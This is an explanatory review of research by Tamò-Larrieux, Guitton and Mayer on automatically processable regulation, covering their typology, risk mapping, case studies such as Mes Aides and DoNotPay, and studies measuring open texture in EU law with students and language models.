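# Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, Clement Guitton and Simon Mayer on automatically processable regulation

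## What is automatically processable regulation, and how do the three authors classify it?

Automatically processable regulation (APR) is regulation that someone has deliberately expressed, for a specific purpose, in a form a computer can process. Examples include an online calculator that works out whether a family qualifies for a housing benefit and software that helps a supreme court decide which appeals to hear. Encoding, which means turning legal text into program code or formal logic, was mostly academic from the 1980s until governments and companies took it up over the past decade or so. Their tools now reach people who have never heard of the field.

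The term comes from three researchers in Switzerland. Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux is a legal scholar at the University of Lausanne. Clement Guitton, whose background is in political science, and Simon Mayer, a computer scientist, work at the University of St. Gallen.

Their main line of joint work starts with *A Typology of Automatically Processable Regulation* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer, 2022), which classifies projects along three dimensions. Later that year, the same three published *Mapping the Issues of Automated Legal Systems*, a list of social problems that such projects can cause. In 2024, they turned to practice in two papers by Guitton, Mayer and a wider group of colleagues. *Responsible automatically processable regulation* gives project teams a set of guiding questions, and *A Proxy for Assessing the Automatic Encodability of Regulation* looks for a way to judge in advance how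 well a regulation lends itself to encoding. A later 2024 paper, written with the Maastricht legal scholar Gijs van Dijck, deals with vague terms in law. The 2025 book *AI and Law*, by Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer, covers most of this work for a general reader and adds exercises.

### Definition and terminology

"Law in a computer" can mean law that a machine reads or law that a machine executes. Machine-readable law is text with tags that mark where a section begins, when it took effect and which statute it amends. A lawyer can search thousands of such documents in a second but still has to work out what the words mean for the client. Machine-executable law consists of rules that a program applies to facts. For example, someone enters an income and a tax bill and gets back an amount of money. In practice, the distinction is often unclear. Rules as Code is a movement to publish official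 rules as code, and COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, cites a definition of it that says computers should be able to both read and use the rules.

APR covers both kinds. Under the authors' short definition, in their 2024 paper on responsible APR, the regulation must be in a form that a machine can process automatically, and there must be "a clear intention of doing so". The second condition would exclude a scanned statute on a website that a search engine happens to index, because nobody prepared it for automatic processing.

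Guitton and colleagues coined the term "automatically processable regulation" (APR) because, they argue, scholars were using the field's existing names with different premises in mind, which made it hard to apply one group's findings to another's projects. Those names included computational law, code-driven law, legal informatics, legal AI and Rules as Code. The complaint is fair, because the terms differ in scope. The OECD, in a definition that the book quotes, reserves "rules as code" for an official version of the rules, while the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt's "code-driven law" also covers code that two private parties write into a contract. A warning about one may therefore not hold for the other. APR also covers a private company's app for fighting parking fines, which the OECD's definition excludes.

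The term is so broad that it fits some systems only loosely. A benefits calculator contains the rules of a statute, line by line. Victor, a system at Brazil's Supreme Court, learned from more than 118,000 past appeals which cases matter enough to society for the court to hear. The authors count Victor as APR, though nobody wrote down the patterns it learned as rules, and only a generous reading makes them "regulation expressed in a form" of any sort.

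### Encoding a sentence with a missing comma

Encoding a law requires settling its ambiguities, as the book shows with a dispute over overtime pay in the US state of Maine. Maine's overtime law exempted several kinds of work with perishable food: canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, and then "packing for shipment or distribution". Drivers for Oakhurst Dairy, who distributed such food but did not pack it, sued for overtime. The law could be read as exempting distribution itself, or only packing, whether for shipment or for distribution. Whoever encodes the law must choose a reading before the program can run, and each reading gives a different rule.

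```
Company's reading
IF   the work is canning OR ... OR storing
     OR (packing for shipment) OR (distribution)
THEN no overtime premium is due

Drivers' reading
IF   the work is canning OR ... OR storing
     OR packing (for shipment OR for distribution)
THEN no overtime premium is due
```

Suppose a driver works 50 hours in a week at an assumed $20 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours. Under the company's rule, the exemption applies to the driver's work, so the pay is 50 × $20, or $1,000. Under the drivers' rule, it does not apply, so the pay is 40 × $20 plus 10 × $30, or $1,100. Both programs run without an error message, but the placement of a bracket changes the driver's weekly pay by $100.

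The federal appeals court for the First Circuit decided the case, *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*, in the drivers' favour in 2017, and the company later settled. The court found the wording ambiguous and sided with the drivers because Maine's courts read wage laws generously, in line with their protective purpose. This ground is narrower than the one Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues give, which is that the lack of a comma showed the court that the phrase referred only to packing. The difference matters to an encoder, who cannot derive the winning rule from the sentence alone and also needs a principle of interpretation from outside it.

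The authors argue that a team of lawyers and programmers who had to encode the sentence would probably have noticed the problem. They cite New Zealand, where a government team reported that writing out rules for a computer exposed gaps in the logic of the legislation. This is plausible, because code forces someone to decide where the brackets go. But a programmer who sees only one reading will place them just as confidently, and the finished program won't show that the sentence was ambiguous.

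### Open texture

The comma created an ambiguity in the narrow sense, meaning that the sentence had two readings and a better drafter could have removed one. Other words in the same law, such as "perishable", can't be fixed that way. Fresh milk is perishable, but punctuation can't settle whether long-life milk that keeps for six months is too.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this property open texture. According to *Metis AI* (2026), Hart saw any legal concept as having a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". His best-known example is a rule that bars vehicles from a park. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* considers how a software developer would handle this rule. If the developer defines "vehicle" as a passenger car, the definition leaves open how to treat a truck, a wheelchair or a pram, and a longer list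 would still leave some cases unclear.

Legislators often use vague words such as "reasonable", "fair" or "unconscionable" on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that they do so to give courts discretion to fit the rule to the case. British guidance for drivers is also vague, telling them to overtake only when there is "a suitable gap" ahead. A human driver can follow that, but Guitton and colleagues point out that an automated car needs the size of the gap for each speed, rate of acceleration and kind of weather. Whoever supplies those figures interprets the rule for everyone who rides in the car.

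The three authors use "open texture" more broadly than Hart did, to cover vague, ambiguous, under-specified and abstract terms, so the Maine sentence counts as well. This is convenient for a programmer, because any such term stops the work. But it groups drafting mistakes that everyone would like to fix with leeway that parliament granted on purpose, and the two call for opposite responses.

### The three dimensions

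The typology classifies projects by their primary aim, the potential for divergence of interests and the degree of mediation by computers, rather than by the wording of the law. The authors wanted researchers to be able to place a project in the typology, see how it relates to others, and anticipate problems common to projects in that position.

**Primary aim** can be either accessibility or efficiency. Accessibility projects help people find and understand the law that applies to them, while efficiency projects save time and effort in legal work. The book classifies a project as an accessibility project if the beneficiary can be a layperson, as opposed to a legal professional, and the sponsor presents the project as benefiting laypeople rather than the state or the profession. Otherwise, it is an efficiency project. The authors regard this as the most intuitive of the dimensions, and it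 corrects the tendency to assume that people automate only to work faster.

**Potential for divergence of interests** describes how far the interests of a project's sponsors, builders, users and intended beneficiaries could differ. At the low end, a single body fills nearly all these roles, or everyone wants the same thing. At the high end, a ministry might pay for a tool that another office would rather see fail. The authors arrived at this dimension after interviewing people who had worked on such projects and noticing that some projects were far more prone to politics than others. They score it from 1 to 4 in two ways, by the number of distinct actors and by the disagreement they observe, and keep the higher score. A project with only two parties can therefore still score 4 if the two disagree strongly.

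**Degree of mediation by computers** runs from tools in which people have written and can edit every rule to systems that derive their behaviour from masses of data with little human guidance. The authors included it because APR does not have to push people out of the process, and how far it does so varies from project to project. They give 0 to 4 points each for the complexity of the area of law, the complexity of the code and the reliance on data, and combine the three as a distance from zero:

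mediation = √(data² + code² + domain²), rounded to the nearest 0.5

The maximum score is 7. The book gives two examples. Mes Aides, a French benefits simulator, gets 3 for law, 2 for code and 0 for data, for a total score of √13, rounded to 3.5. A reported Estonian project to settle small claims by software gets 3 in each category, for a total score of √27, rounded to 5.

Because the formula squares the points for each factor, it favors extremes. A project with 4 points on one factor and none on the others scores 4, while a project with 2 points on each scores 3.5, although it has more points in total. More seriously, none of the three factors measures whether a person reviews the result or whether the result binds anyone. The formula uses the complexity of the law as a proxy for these, on the reasoning that complicated law pushes developers toward machine learning. Mes Aides scores halfway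 up the scale even though people wrote all its rules and a separate office made every real decision. The authors acknowledge that much of the scoring also rests on assumption, because agencies rarely publish their code or publicize their disputes.

### Rates Rebate, Mes Aides and DoNotPay

New Zealand's Rates Rebate calculator is about as simple as APR gets. "Rates" are local property taxes, and the Rates Rebate Act refunds part of them to households on low incomes. In 2018 a government innovation lab brought designers, legislative drafters, policy analysts and developers together for three weeks to turn the Act into code. They modelled the decisions first, then defined the key terms, then wrote the rules in OpenFisca, a free platform for simulating the effects of tax and benefit law. The book gives the core of the Act, in its 2021 version, as a formula. The rebate is the smaller of $665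 and the following amount, and never less than zero:

⅔ × (rates − 160) − ⅛ × (last year's income − 26,510 − 500 × dependants)

A household that pays $2,000 in rates, earned $33,010 last year and has one dependant gets $1,226.67 minus $750, or $476.67.

Even here, encoding went wrong more than once. The authors found that the lab had oversimplified the formula and made it wrong, and they got no answer when they inquired about it. Their own version also contains an error. The Act reduces the rebate when income exceeds the threshold, but the printed formula also increases the rebate when income is below it. A household with $700 in rates, an income of $18,510 and no dependants should get two-thirds of $540, which is $360. The formula adds $1,000 to that and returns the maximum of $665. Careful people made these mistakes with a rule that consists of arithmetic, so there is little reason to expect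 that encoding a word like "reasonable" will go smoothly.

Mes Aides ("my benefits") ran into more trouble. The French state launched it in 2014, under President François Hollande, so that residents could check their eligibility for up to 30 benefit schemes in one place. The office that handled claims refused to share its software, although French law required the state to publish such code, so the Mes Aides team had to encode the rules from scratch. They built a simulation that estimated outcomes but did not decide claims. Opponents inside the administration expected more fraud, a flood of queries, and arguments with applicants whom the office turned down after the website had encouraged them. The public still liked the site, but it is hard to say how much because the book gives the number of connections in 2019 as 2.3 million in one chapter and 10 million in another. The ministry shut the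 site in 2020, a citizens' group copied the code and relaunched it, and the state later directed users to other simulators.

The developer Joshua Browder built DoNotPay in Britain in 2015 to help motorists contest parking fines. It spread to the United States and to other legal tasks, and the company advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 Browder announced that its AI would whisper arguments to a defendant in a US courtroom. He withdrew the plan two days later after prosecutors, according to the book, threatened jail. A law firm sued the company for practising law without a licence, but the judge dismissed the suit for lack of real damage.

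The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, got further with a complaint it announced in September 2024. It charged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had employed no attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal. The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0 on 16 January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also forbids DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has the evidence (FTC, 2025).

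The authors treat all three as accessibility projects. The book gives scores for Mes Aides but leaves the other two as exercises for the reader, so the table describes in words how the book's criteria apply to those two.

| Project | Primary aim | Potential for divergence of interests | Degree of mediation by computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates Rebate | Accessibility: residents can see what refund the Act gives them | Fairly low: a government lab built it in the open, and the authors observed no backlash | Low: one short Act, hand-written rules, no data from past cases |
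| Mes Aides | Accessibility: residents can check many benefits at once | High (4 of 4): the office that ran the benefits opposed the people who built the tool | Middling (3.5 of 7): many interlocking laws, moderately complex code, no data from past cases |
| DoNotPay | Accessibility: laypeople can contest a fine without a lawyer | Low for parking fines, higher later: a company selling subscriptions, customers who needed sound advice | Low to middling at first, with what seems to have been a rule-based system; higher once it moved to an AI chatbot |

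### Hard cases

Few projects have only one aim. The authors concede that nearly every accessibility project saves somebody time, and they suggest that Mes Aides may have spared the benefits office some hopeless applications, although the office itself expected the opposite. They therefore classify each project by its primary aim and treat the others as side effects. This works when one aim is clearly primary, but less well for a Canadian project that encoded a two-page regulation on overtime for truck drivers. Drivers and their employers could use the result to plan their weeks, and regulators could use it to check on the employers. Drivers are laypeople, so the answer to the book's first question is yes, but the second has no clear answer because the tool served both the state and the people it regulates.

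It can also be hard to tell which users are laypeople. In 2019, 1,970 visitors came to Mes Aides more than a hundred times each, and the authors believe they were social workers looking things up for clients. Lawyers are close to laypeople outside their own specialty; a privacy lawyer, for example, will struggle with a bond issue. The authors still define "layperson" narrowly, arguing that any lawyer knows where to look and can ask colleagues for free. They admit that this definition is restrictive, but it seems reasonable.

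DoNotPay has been, at different times, a rule-based helper for parking fines and a chatbot marketed as a substitute for a lawyer. These two versions differ on two of the typology's three dimensions. A classification therefore needs a date, and a project needs a new classification when its technology or customers change.

Oddly, DoNotPay's classification by aim never changes. The book's second question is how the sponsor presents the project, and DoNotPay always presented itself as a service for ordinary people, so it still counted as an accessibility project when the FTC accused it of promising legal help it had never checked. The typology relies on the sponsor's description for a claim that the FTC wanted supported by evidence.

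## What does encoding law put at risk, and which projects carry the most risk?

*Mapping the Issues of Automated Legal Systems* (online August 2022, print September 2023) lists the problems that a project's position in the typology should help to predict. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues collected these problems from the literature, sorted them by dimension, and rated ten real projects against the list. They recognize that such a long list could read as a case against APR, which they say they do not oppose. They want the people who build such systems to know about the problems early enough to address them.

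The list has twelve categories. The authors place each under the dimension that they think affects it most.

| Dimension | Category | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation by computers | Representativeness | The code misses vague terms, changing norms or new statutes, or lawyers and programmers misunderstand each other |
| Mediation by computers | Balance | Legal certainty crowds out fairness and context |
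| Mediation by computers | Agency | People lose control over decisions and the room to disobey |
| Mediation by computers | Pace | Instant decisions leave no time for empathy or adjustment |
| Mediation by computers | Workforce | Legal and administrative jobs change or disappear |
| Mediation by computers | Transparency of the encoding | Outsiders can't see how or why the law became this code |
| Divergence of interests | Affordability | Private tools cost too much for those who need them |
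| Divergence of interests | Usability | Laypeople can't find their way through the tool |
| Divergence of interests | Oversight of the outcome | Results stay hidden, or no competent body checks them |
| Divergence of interests | Responsibility | Nobody answers for a mistake |
| Primary aim | Simulation | Users take an estimate for a decision |
| Primary aim | Contestability | People can't challenge the code or the decision |

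Some of these placements are debatable. The paper bases the need for contestability mostly on who issues a decision and whom it affects, since a state, unlike a private app, can fine people. This reasoning seems to fit divergence of interests better than a project's aim.

### Interpretation

An encoder of the Maine overtime law had to choose between two readings, and later work suggests that such choices are routine. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which people with legal training encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. It also cites a study of Italy's electoral law in which different deputies won seats depending on which reading was applied to the 2022 results.

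Vague terms leave courts discretion, and Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues add that these terms often reflect political compromises. An encoder can either write sub-rules for every situation that might come up, which the authors consider neither feasible nor sensible, or build a system that works out the context itself. They found the early research on such systems promising but doubted that it captured enough of how a judge weighs one person's needs against another's.

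Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer published a few months before ChatGPT was released. Language models can now turn a statute into formal rules without help, but doing so still requires choosing how to read it. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared eight language models' encodings of an EU rule on biometric data, which has an exception for law enforcement. Four models exempted any use by law enforcement, and the other four did so only if the police had acquired the data lawfully. The European Commission and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch disagree about the same clause, so neither group of models had simply made a mistake.

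Even a good encoding can go out of date. Parliament may amend the statute, for example by raising the income threshold in New Zealand's rates rebate, and then someone has to change a number in the program. The authors think technical solutions can help most with this kind of change. Courts and society may also come to understand the same words differently. The meaning of "reasonable" conduct by an employer, for example, can change without any amendment to the statute, and a program that encodes the old meaning will keep applying it.

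The authors call it freezing when a system repeats past applications of the law without regard to the social context that produced them. Hildebrandt uses the same image in the subtitle of *Code-driven Law*, "Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past". The related fear of "legal singularity" is that a single interpretation will prevail as the only right one. When human officials disagree, their conflicting decisions eventually reach a court that has to settle the point. A program gives every applicant the same reading, so it doesn't produce the conflicting decisions that would bring the point to court.

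Consistency matters because people need to foresee the legal effects of what they do, and two families with the same income should get the same benefit. Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer accept that legal certainty is valuable and object only to ranking it above everything else. They cite Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher who concluded after the Second World War that a statute which makes no attempt at justice is not law at all. A benefits calculator raises a far less extreme problem, but still a real one. A clerk who sees that a rule produces an absurd result can ask a superior for an exception, while a program can grant only the exceptions that someone has written into it.

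### Legitimacy

If encoding a law involves choosing how to read it, it matters who does the encoding. Legislators, judges and lawyers have been the gatekeepers of the law, and Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues expect software developers to join them. Voters can remove a legislator and a higher court can overrule a judge, but a developer who decides what "income" means in a benefits program answers to a project manager. The authors warn that, in the extreme case, politicians and citizens could lose much of their role in making and applying law.

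Having lawyers and programmers work together is the obvious precaution, and New Zealand managed it. In Canada, part of a project ended because outside technical experts needed a security clearance to work with the legislative drafters, and people from private companies could not get one. Someone must also check that the finished code matches the law. Parliaments, ministries and courts could all claim that job, and the authors expect disputes over it, as well as a shortage of people who can read both a statute and a program.

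When something goes wrong, the fault may lie in the encoding, the data or the wider implementation. A system can also do exactly what its designers specified and still produce a result nobody wanted. The authors think it will be unusually hard to say who is responsible for such mistakes, because APR mostly lacks the established procedures that law has for correcting a bad judgment.

Their example is a scandal at the UK Post Office. In the paper's account, a private company called Horizon supplied a fraud detection scheme, and 39 workers went to jail for theft because their accounts did not match its figures. Horizon is actually the name of the software, and ICL Pathway, part of the Japanese company Fujitsu, developed it, according to the official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). It was not built to detect fraud. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* describes a system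 that replaced paper accounts at about 14,000 branches and handled sales at the counter.

The paper's figure of 39 also understates the scale. The inquiry found that courts had wrongly convicted "many hundreds of people", and that the Post Office had held many thousands responsible for losses that did not exist. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. The authors' 2025 book gives a better account, identifying Fujitsu as the software's creator and explaining that the software tracked cash. It describes a postmaster in Falkirk, Scotland, who saw a £4 gain on one screen and a £13,000 loss on another for the same stock. According to the book, the Post Office did not try to find out whether the error had occurred elsewhere.

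Given these corrections, Horizon can serve only as an analogy for APR, because it did not encode a law. It produced faulty accounts, which people at the Post Office treated as proof of theft. The inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses, and that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known. So the main difficulty was not that complicated software had hidden who was at fault. The inquiry blames both institutions as well as individuals, although it has no power to rule on civil or criminal liability. An APR project could assign every responsibility on paper and still fail in this way if the people responsible deny the errors.

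Legitimacy also suffers when the public misunderstands what a tool does. Users of a simulation such as Mes Aides or the Rates Rebate calculator may think that filling in the form counts as applying, or that the benefits office uses the same program. If the calculator wrongly shows that someone qualifies, the error comes to light when the office rejects the claim. But someone wrongly shown as ineligible may never apply, so no official can correct the mistake. The authors therefore reject the idea that errors in non-binding tools are harmless.

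They also want the public to debate two things before governments commit to automation. One is how far the state must go in making law accessible. Publishing a statute does little for a person who can't understand it, and Britain began to publish its court judgments systematically only in April 2022. The authors see much to gain from APR here. It can give people a starting point without a lawyer's bill, and it can help a law achieve its purpose, since families won't claim a benefit if they don't know they qualify. But they cite a warning by the legal scholars Blank and Osofsky that tools that make the law look simpler than it is may give poorer people worse advice than richer people get from lawyers.

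The other question is whether legal work needs to be faster, and what people would give up for speed. The authors call the promise of lower costs a dangerous misconception, given how many projects have failed. They ask what backlog of court cases a society would accept, and how much it would pay to stay at that level. A government can put these ordinary budget questions to voters before it buys any software.

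### The rule of law

People can hold a decision-maker to the law only if they can find out what rule the decision-maker applied. Statutes and judgments are public, but the choices that turn them into code may not be. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a program that some American judges use to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. They say the public learns the judge's ruling but not the program's output, so the defendant can't contest that output. This is too sweeping. In *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), the best-known case about COMPAS, the defendant had seen his risk scores and objected that he could not examine how the program had calculated them.

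Their comparison with speed cameras is more useful. Few drivers know how a speed camera works, but they learn their measured speed, regulations set a tolerance for error, and they can contest the ticket. The authors conclude that the trouble with COMPAS comes less from its algorithm than from the procedures around it. If they are right, publishing source code is only part of the answer, and the less helpful part for most people who receive a decision.

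A stronger worry is "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. This can mean that a system's result overrides any human's, or that people gradually lose the ability to understand and take part in legal decisions. The authors connect it with civil disobedience. Citizens have sometimes changed unjust laws by breaking them, and Henry David Thoreau and Martin Luther King both defended doing so on grounds of conscience. Software can make breaking the law impossible. A driver who is rushing an injured child to hospital can pass a speed camera at 90 and explain it to a judge afterwards. If the car enforces the limit itself, the driver can't choose to speed and justify it later.

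The authors are unsure what a right to disobey a program would look like. The philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public act, but a person who quietly bypasses an automated rule may not want to act publicly. The authors suggest that "conscientious objection" may be a better name for this. In the 2025 book, they add that automation does not inherently remove people's capacity to disobey, which remains as long as humans can overrule the machine. This seems right, and it narrows the concern to systems that enforce a rule directly or that officials cannot override.

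The same problem arises in practice when people try to contest decisions. A person may need to challenge one decision or the encoding behind thousands of them, and ordinary legal procedure handles challenges to the encoding badly because few lawyers can read the code. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* describes how courts must first decide whether an algorithm's output is a decision they can review, part of a larger process, or a technical step outside public law.

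Horizon illustrates this risk better than it illustrates the problem of responsibility. British law presumes that computer evidence is accurate, so a defendant has to show a fault in a system that someone else owns. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing in Britain, has called for a review of that presumption, and the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in 2025. By the BCS's count, more than 900 subpostmasters had faced wrongful prosecution by then.

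The authors also see a dilemma in giving everyone a proper appeal. If a civil servant has to work backwards from the program's answer to find reasons for it, the program has saved little work. If an independent body hears appeals instead, everyone who gets an unfavourable answer is likely to appeal, and humans end up deciding those cases from the beginning. They suggest this could make APR "close to useless".

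Whether appeals cancel out the work saved by automation depends on how many there are and how long each takes. Suppose a benefits office automates 10,000 claims, the program refuses 4,000, and all 4,000 applicants appeal. If an appeal takes a person as long as an ordinary claim, the office still saves 60% of the work. The saving disappears only if each appeal takes two and a half times as long. This could happen where the law is complicated, but a simple scheme with few refusals would still save much of the work. The dilemma is therefore most serious for systems that refuse many people on grounds that are hard to check.

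### Ten projects and 210 ratings

To see which projects run these risks, the authors assessed the ten from their typology paper. They divided the twelve categories into 21 issues and rated each project on every issue, with 1 for high risk and 0 for low risk, for a total of 210 ratings. They left out the matters for public debate, which they considered too normative to score. They rated the projects independently, then discussed every disagreement and resolved as many as they could.

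The ratings measure exposure to a risk, not whether any harm occurred, which the authors often had too little information to establish. They could have surveyed the project teams, but feared that participants would misunderstand the questions. The original description of the exercise is safer to rely on than the one in the 2024 paper by Guitton and colleagues, which describes it in stronger terms, as finding out through interviews whether each issue was "actually relevant" to a project.

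The authors first compared efficiency projects with accessibility projects using a one-tailed t-test. The t statistic is the difference between the two groups' average number of issues, divided by the standard error of that difference:

t = (mean for efficiency − mean for accessibility) / standard error

The authors conclude that efficiency projects raise significantly more issues. They report a t value well above the 2.13 required at the 5% level with four degrees of freedom, and a p value below 0.01, which means that t was at least 3.75. Four degrees of freedom is a cautious choice, because the usual test for two groups of five projects has eight, which lowers the critical value to 1.86.

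The second test is a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the number of issues and the project's distance from the origin of the typology:

distance = √(aim² + divergence² + mediation²)

number of issues = a + b × distance

The values a and b are those that make the line fit best. In the book, Mes Aides scores 4 for divergence and 3.5 for mediation. If accessibility counts as 0, the project's distance is √28.25, or about 5.3. The authors report a highly significant relationship and a high R², the share of the variation in issue counts that the line accounts for. They conclude that the three dimensions together are a good proxy for how many issues a project will have.

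These results are weaker than the p-values suggest, mainly because the same people produced both sets of scores. The authors scored the projects on the typology before rating the risks, so they already knew which projects they considered highly automated or politically difficult. They reply that they did not design the typology to track risk. That is a fair point about the scales, but the ratings were still not blind. The scores also overlap in content. Complex code raises a project's mediation score, and the authors say that complexity makes an encoding less transparent, which is one of the risks they count.

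The authors note that each rating carries only 0.48% of the weight in the analysis. But the tests compare ten projects, and a habit of resolving doubtful cases against efficiency projects would add several issues to each of them. The ten projects are also not a random sample. Several of the accessibility projects are simulations, while efficiency projects such as Brazil's Victor work on real cases, so the t-test can't separate the effect of a project's aim from the effect of its having real consequences.

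The abstract states that project type, mediation and divergence "each impact" the number of issues, but the regression can't show this because it combines all three into a single distance. A project with 3 for divergence and 4 for mediation is exactly as far from the origin as one with 4 and 3, so the regression treats them as the same. Aim may barely affect the distance. If efficiency counts as 1, reclassifying Mes Aides would change its distance only from 5.3 to 5.4. To separate the three effects, the authors would have to enter each dimension on its own, and ten projects are too few to do that with any confidence. The t-test gives some evidence about aim, but neither test isolates the effect of mediation or divergence.

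Finally, the count gives every issue the same weight. A confusing menu adds one to a project's total, and so does the lack of any way to appeal against a fine. The authors left out severity because they thought ratings would be too subjective for others to replicate. That is reasonable for a first study, but the project with the most issues is not necessarily the most dangerous. For example, a calculator that wrongly told thousands of eligible families they qualified for nothing would look safe by this count if it had no other faults.

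## Can vague law be identified in advance, and does guidance improve the design of projects?

If a project team could find the vague words in a statute before writing any code, it would know which parts to leave to people, and might decide not to start the project. Once someone notices that a clause has two readings, a programmer can code both and let the user choose. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of a legal text is open-textured, in their broad sense of the term. Guitton and colleagues addressed the related question of encodability in *A Proxy for Assessing the Automatic Encodability of Regulation* (March 2024).

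### Open texture as a lever

Because a term can become more or less vague over time, Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer model its vagueness with a lever. The lever's right-hand end is low when the term's meaning is settled and rises when the meaning comes into doubt. The position of that end is the term's "Open-Texture Value". Internal forces come from the words themselves and act as a weight on the lever. External forces push it, for example when someone contests a meaning in court or an authority issues a definition. Lateral forces move the fulcrum, which changes how much effect the same push has.

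One of their cases shows all three forces. In Texas, only cars carrying at least two people may use certain highway lanes. A woman who was 34 weeks pregnant got a ticket for driving in one without a passenger. The internal forces gave little reason for doubt, since counting people is easy. The external force was her challenge to the ticket, in which she argued that her unborn child counted now that the US Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*, its earlier ruling protecting abortion. The lateral force was the public importance of that question, which made it easier for a small push to unsettle a term that few drivers had doubted. A ruling would lower the value again, though perhaps only for her case.

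The example shows why no list of vague words can be final, since "people" would not have been on it. But the model includes no way to calculate a term's value from the three forces. The authors also define lateral forces in two ways, as the legal merit of a challenge and as the importance of the issue to society. These can differ, because a hopeless lawsuit may concern an issue that is important to society.

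They tested only the internal forces, using four questions:

- Does the word cover more than one quantity? A "month" can have 28 to 31 days.
- Does it have a broad range of meanings, like "appropriate"?
- Do people disagree about its definition, as with "terrorism"?
- Does it express or presuppose a value, like "liberty"?

A single "yes" is enough to classify a word as open-textured. Annotators were to look for a definition only in the same statute and to ignore any vague words in that definition.

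### Ten pairs of law students

The study had 26 participants, but its figures for agreement come from 20 law students at Maastricht University, who worked in pairs. Between them, they read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers data protection in policing, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The four texts run to more than 53,000 words, so each pair read about 5,000. The authors chose texts they expected to contain many open-textured words.

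In the first round, each student worked alone. They listed open-textured words, rated each word from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and noted which question had prompted the choice. In the second round, each student saw the words that only their partner had listed and decided which to add.

The authors measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

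Average agreement was 0.24 after the first round and 0.70 after the second, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Guitton and colleagues conclude that legal scholars can reach high agreement on which words are open-textured.

The first figure better measures what people find on their own. Suppose two students each flag 10 words out of 100, and 3 of these are the same. They agree on 86 words, but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so κ is only 0.22. If each student then accepts 4 of the 7 words that only the other flagged, κ rises to 0.75. Students were told only to add words, not to remove any, so the second round was almost bound to raise agreement. The second figure is still useful because it shows that law students will accept many of a colleague's suggestions.

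The authors anticipated that students might accept words without thinking, so they checked whether students gave the same mix of reasons in both rounds. The shares were close. The question about values, for instance, accounted for 19.2% of the reasons in the first round and 16.1% in the second. But a student who defers to a partner still has to pick a reason, and would probably pick the obvious one. The authors also cite t-tests with p-values below 0.01 as evidence that the averages were similar, although a p-value that low would normally indicate a difference.

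The students agreed less about how open-textured a word is than the authors suggest. When both partners had listed a word, their ratings differed by an average of 1.10 points in the first round and 1.26 in the second, which the authors call sufficiently small. But two people who each picked a number from 1 to 5 at random would differ by 1.6 points on average, so the students did only somewhat better than chance.

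The amount of open texture in a law also depends on whose judgment counts. Words that both partners found independently appear in 48% of the GDPR's clauses. Including the words added in the second round raises the share to 65%, and including every word that at least one student suspected raises it to 74.8%. The authors see a case for the widest count, because a single person who doubts a word could be enough to start a legal challenge. The widest count also seems right for a team about to write code, because discussing a false alarm takes a few minutes, while a missed word could affect thousands of decisions.

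Before the paired test, two law students and two of the authors compiled a shorter list from the same texts. The table compares the share of clauses each list flags.

| Text | List from two students and two authors | List from ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 61% | 65% |
| Law Enforcement Directive | 63% | 68% |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | 70% | 74% |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 41% | 54% |

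Because the two lists mostly flag the same clauses (κ = 0.75), the authors conclude that four people can do nearly as well as twenty, which would reduce the labor the method requires. But the four included the two authors, who had designed the method. They pruned the students' list and then extended it, partly by searching the clauses it had missed. Another team of four, without the method's designers, might do worse.

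The authors find the percentages sobering, since most clauses contain at least one open-textured word. But a flagged clause may still be possible to encode. The pairs' list includes "month", "any", "other" and "use" alongside "democratic society" and "human dignity". A programmer can fix the length of a month by convention, but can't do the same for human dignity. Both terms count equally, and by this measure the human rights convention looks like the easiest of the four texts to encode. Its figure may be low because much of the convention deals with the running of its court. The lists are more useful for finding clauses to discuss than for ranking whole laws.

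### Language models as annotators

Even four readers take time, so Guitton and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, gave the task to large language models. They had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and Meta's llama-2-70b-chat look for open-textured terms in the GDPR, and asked 12 annotators to assess the output. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged terms that are correct) with recall (the share of correct terms that the model found):

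F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The OpenAI model scored 0.84 and Meta's scored 0.67. The authors suggest that the better model could replace human annotators or work alongside them. They also tried four more models with six different prompts to see how much the findings depended on the choice of model and prompt.

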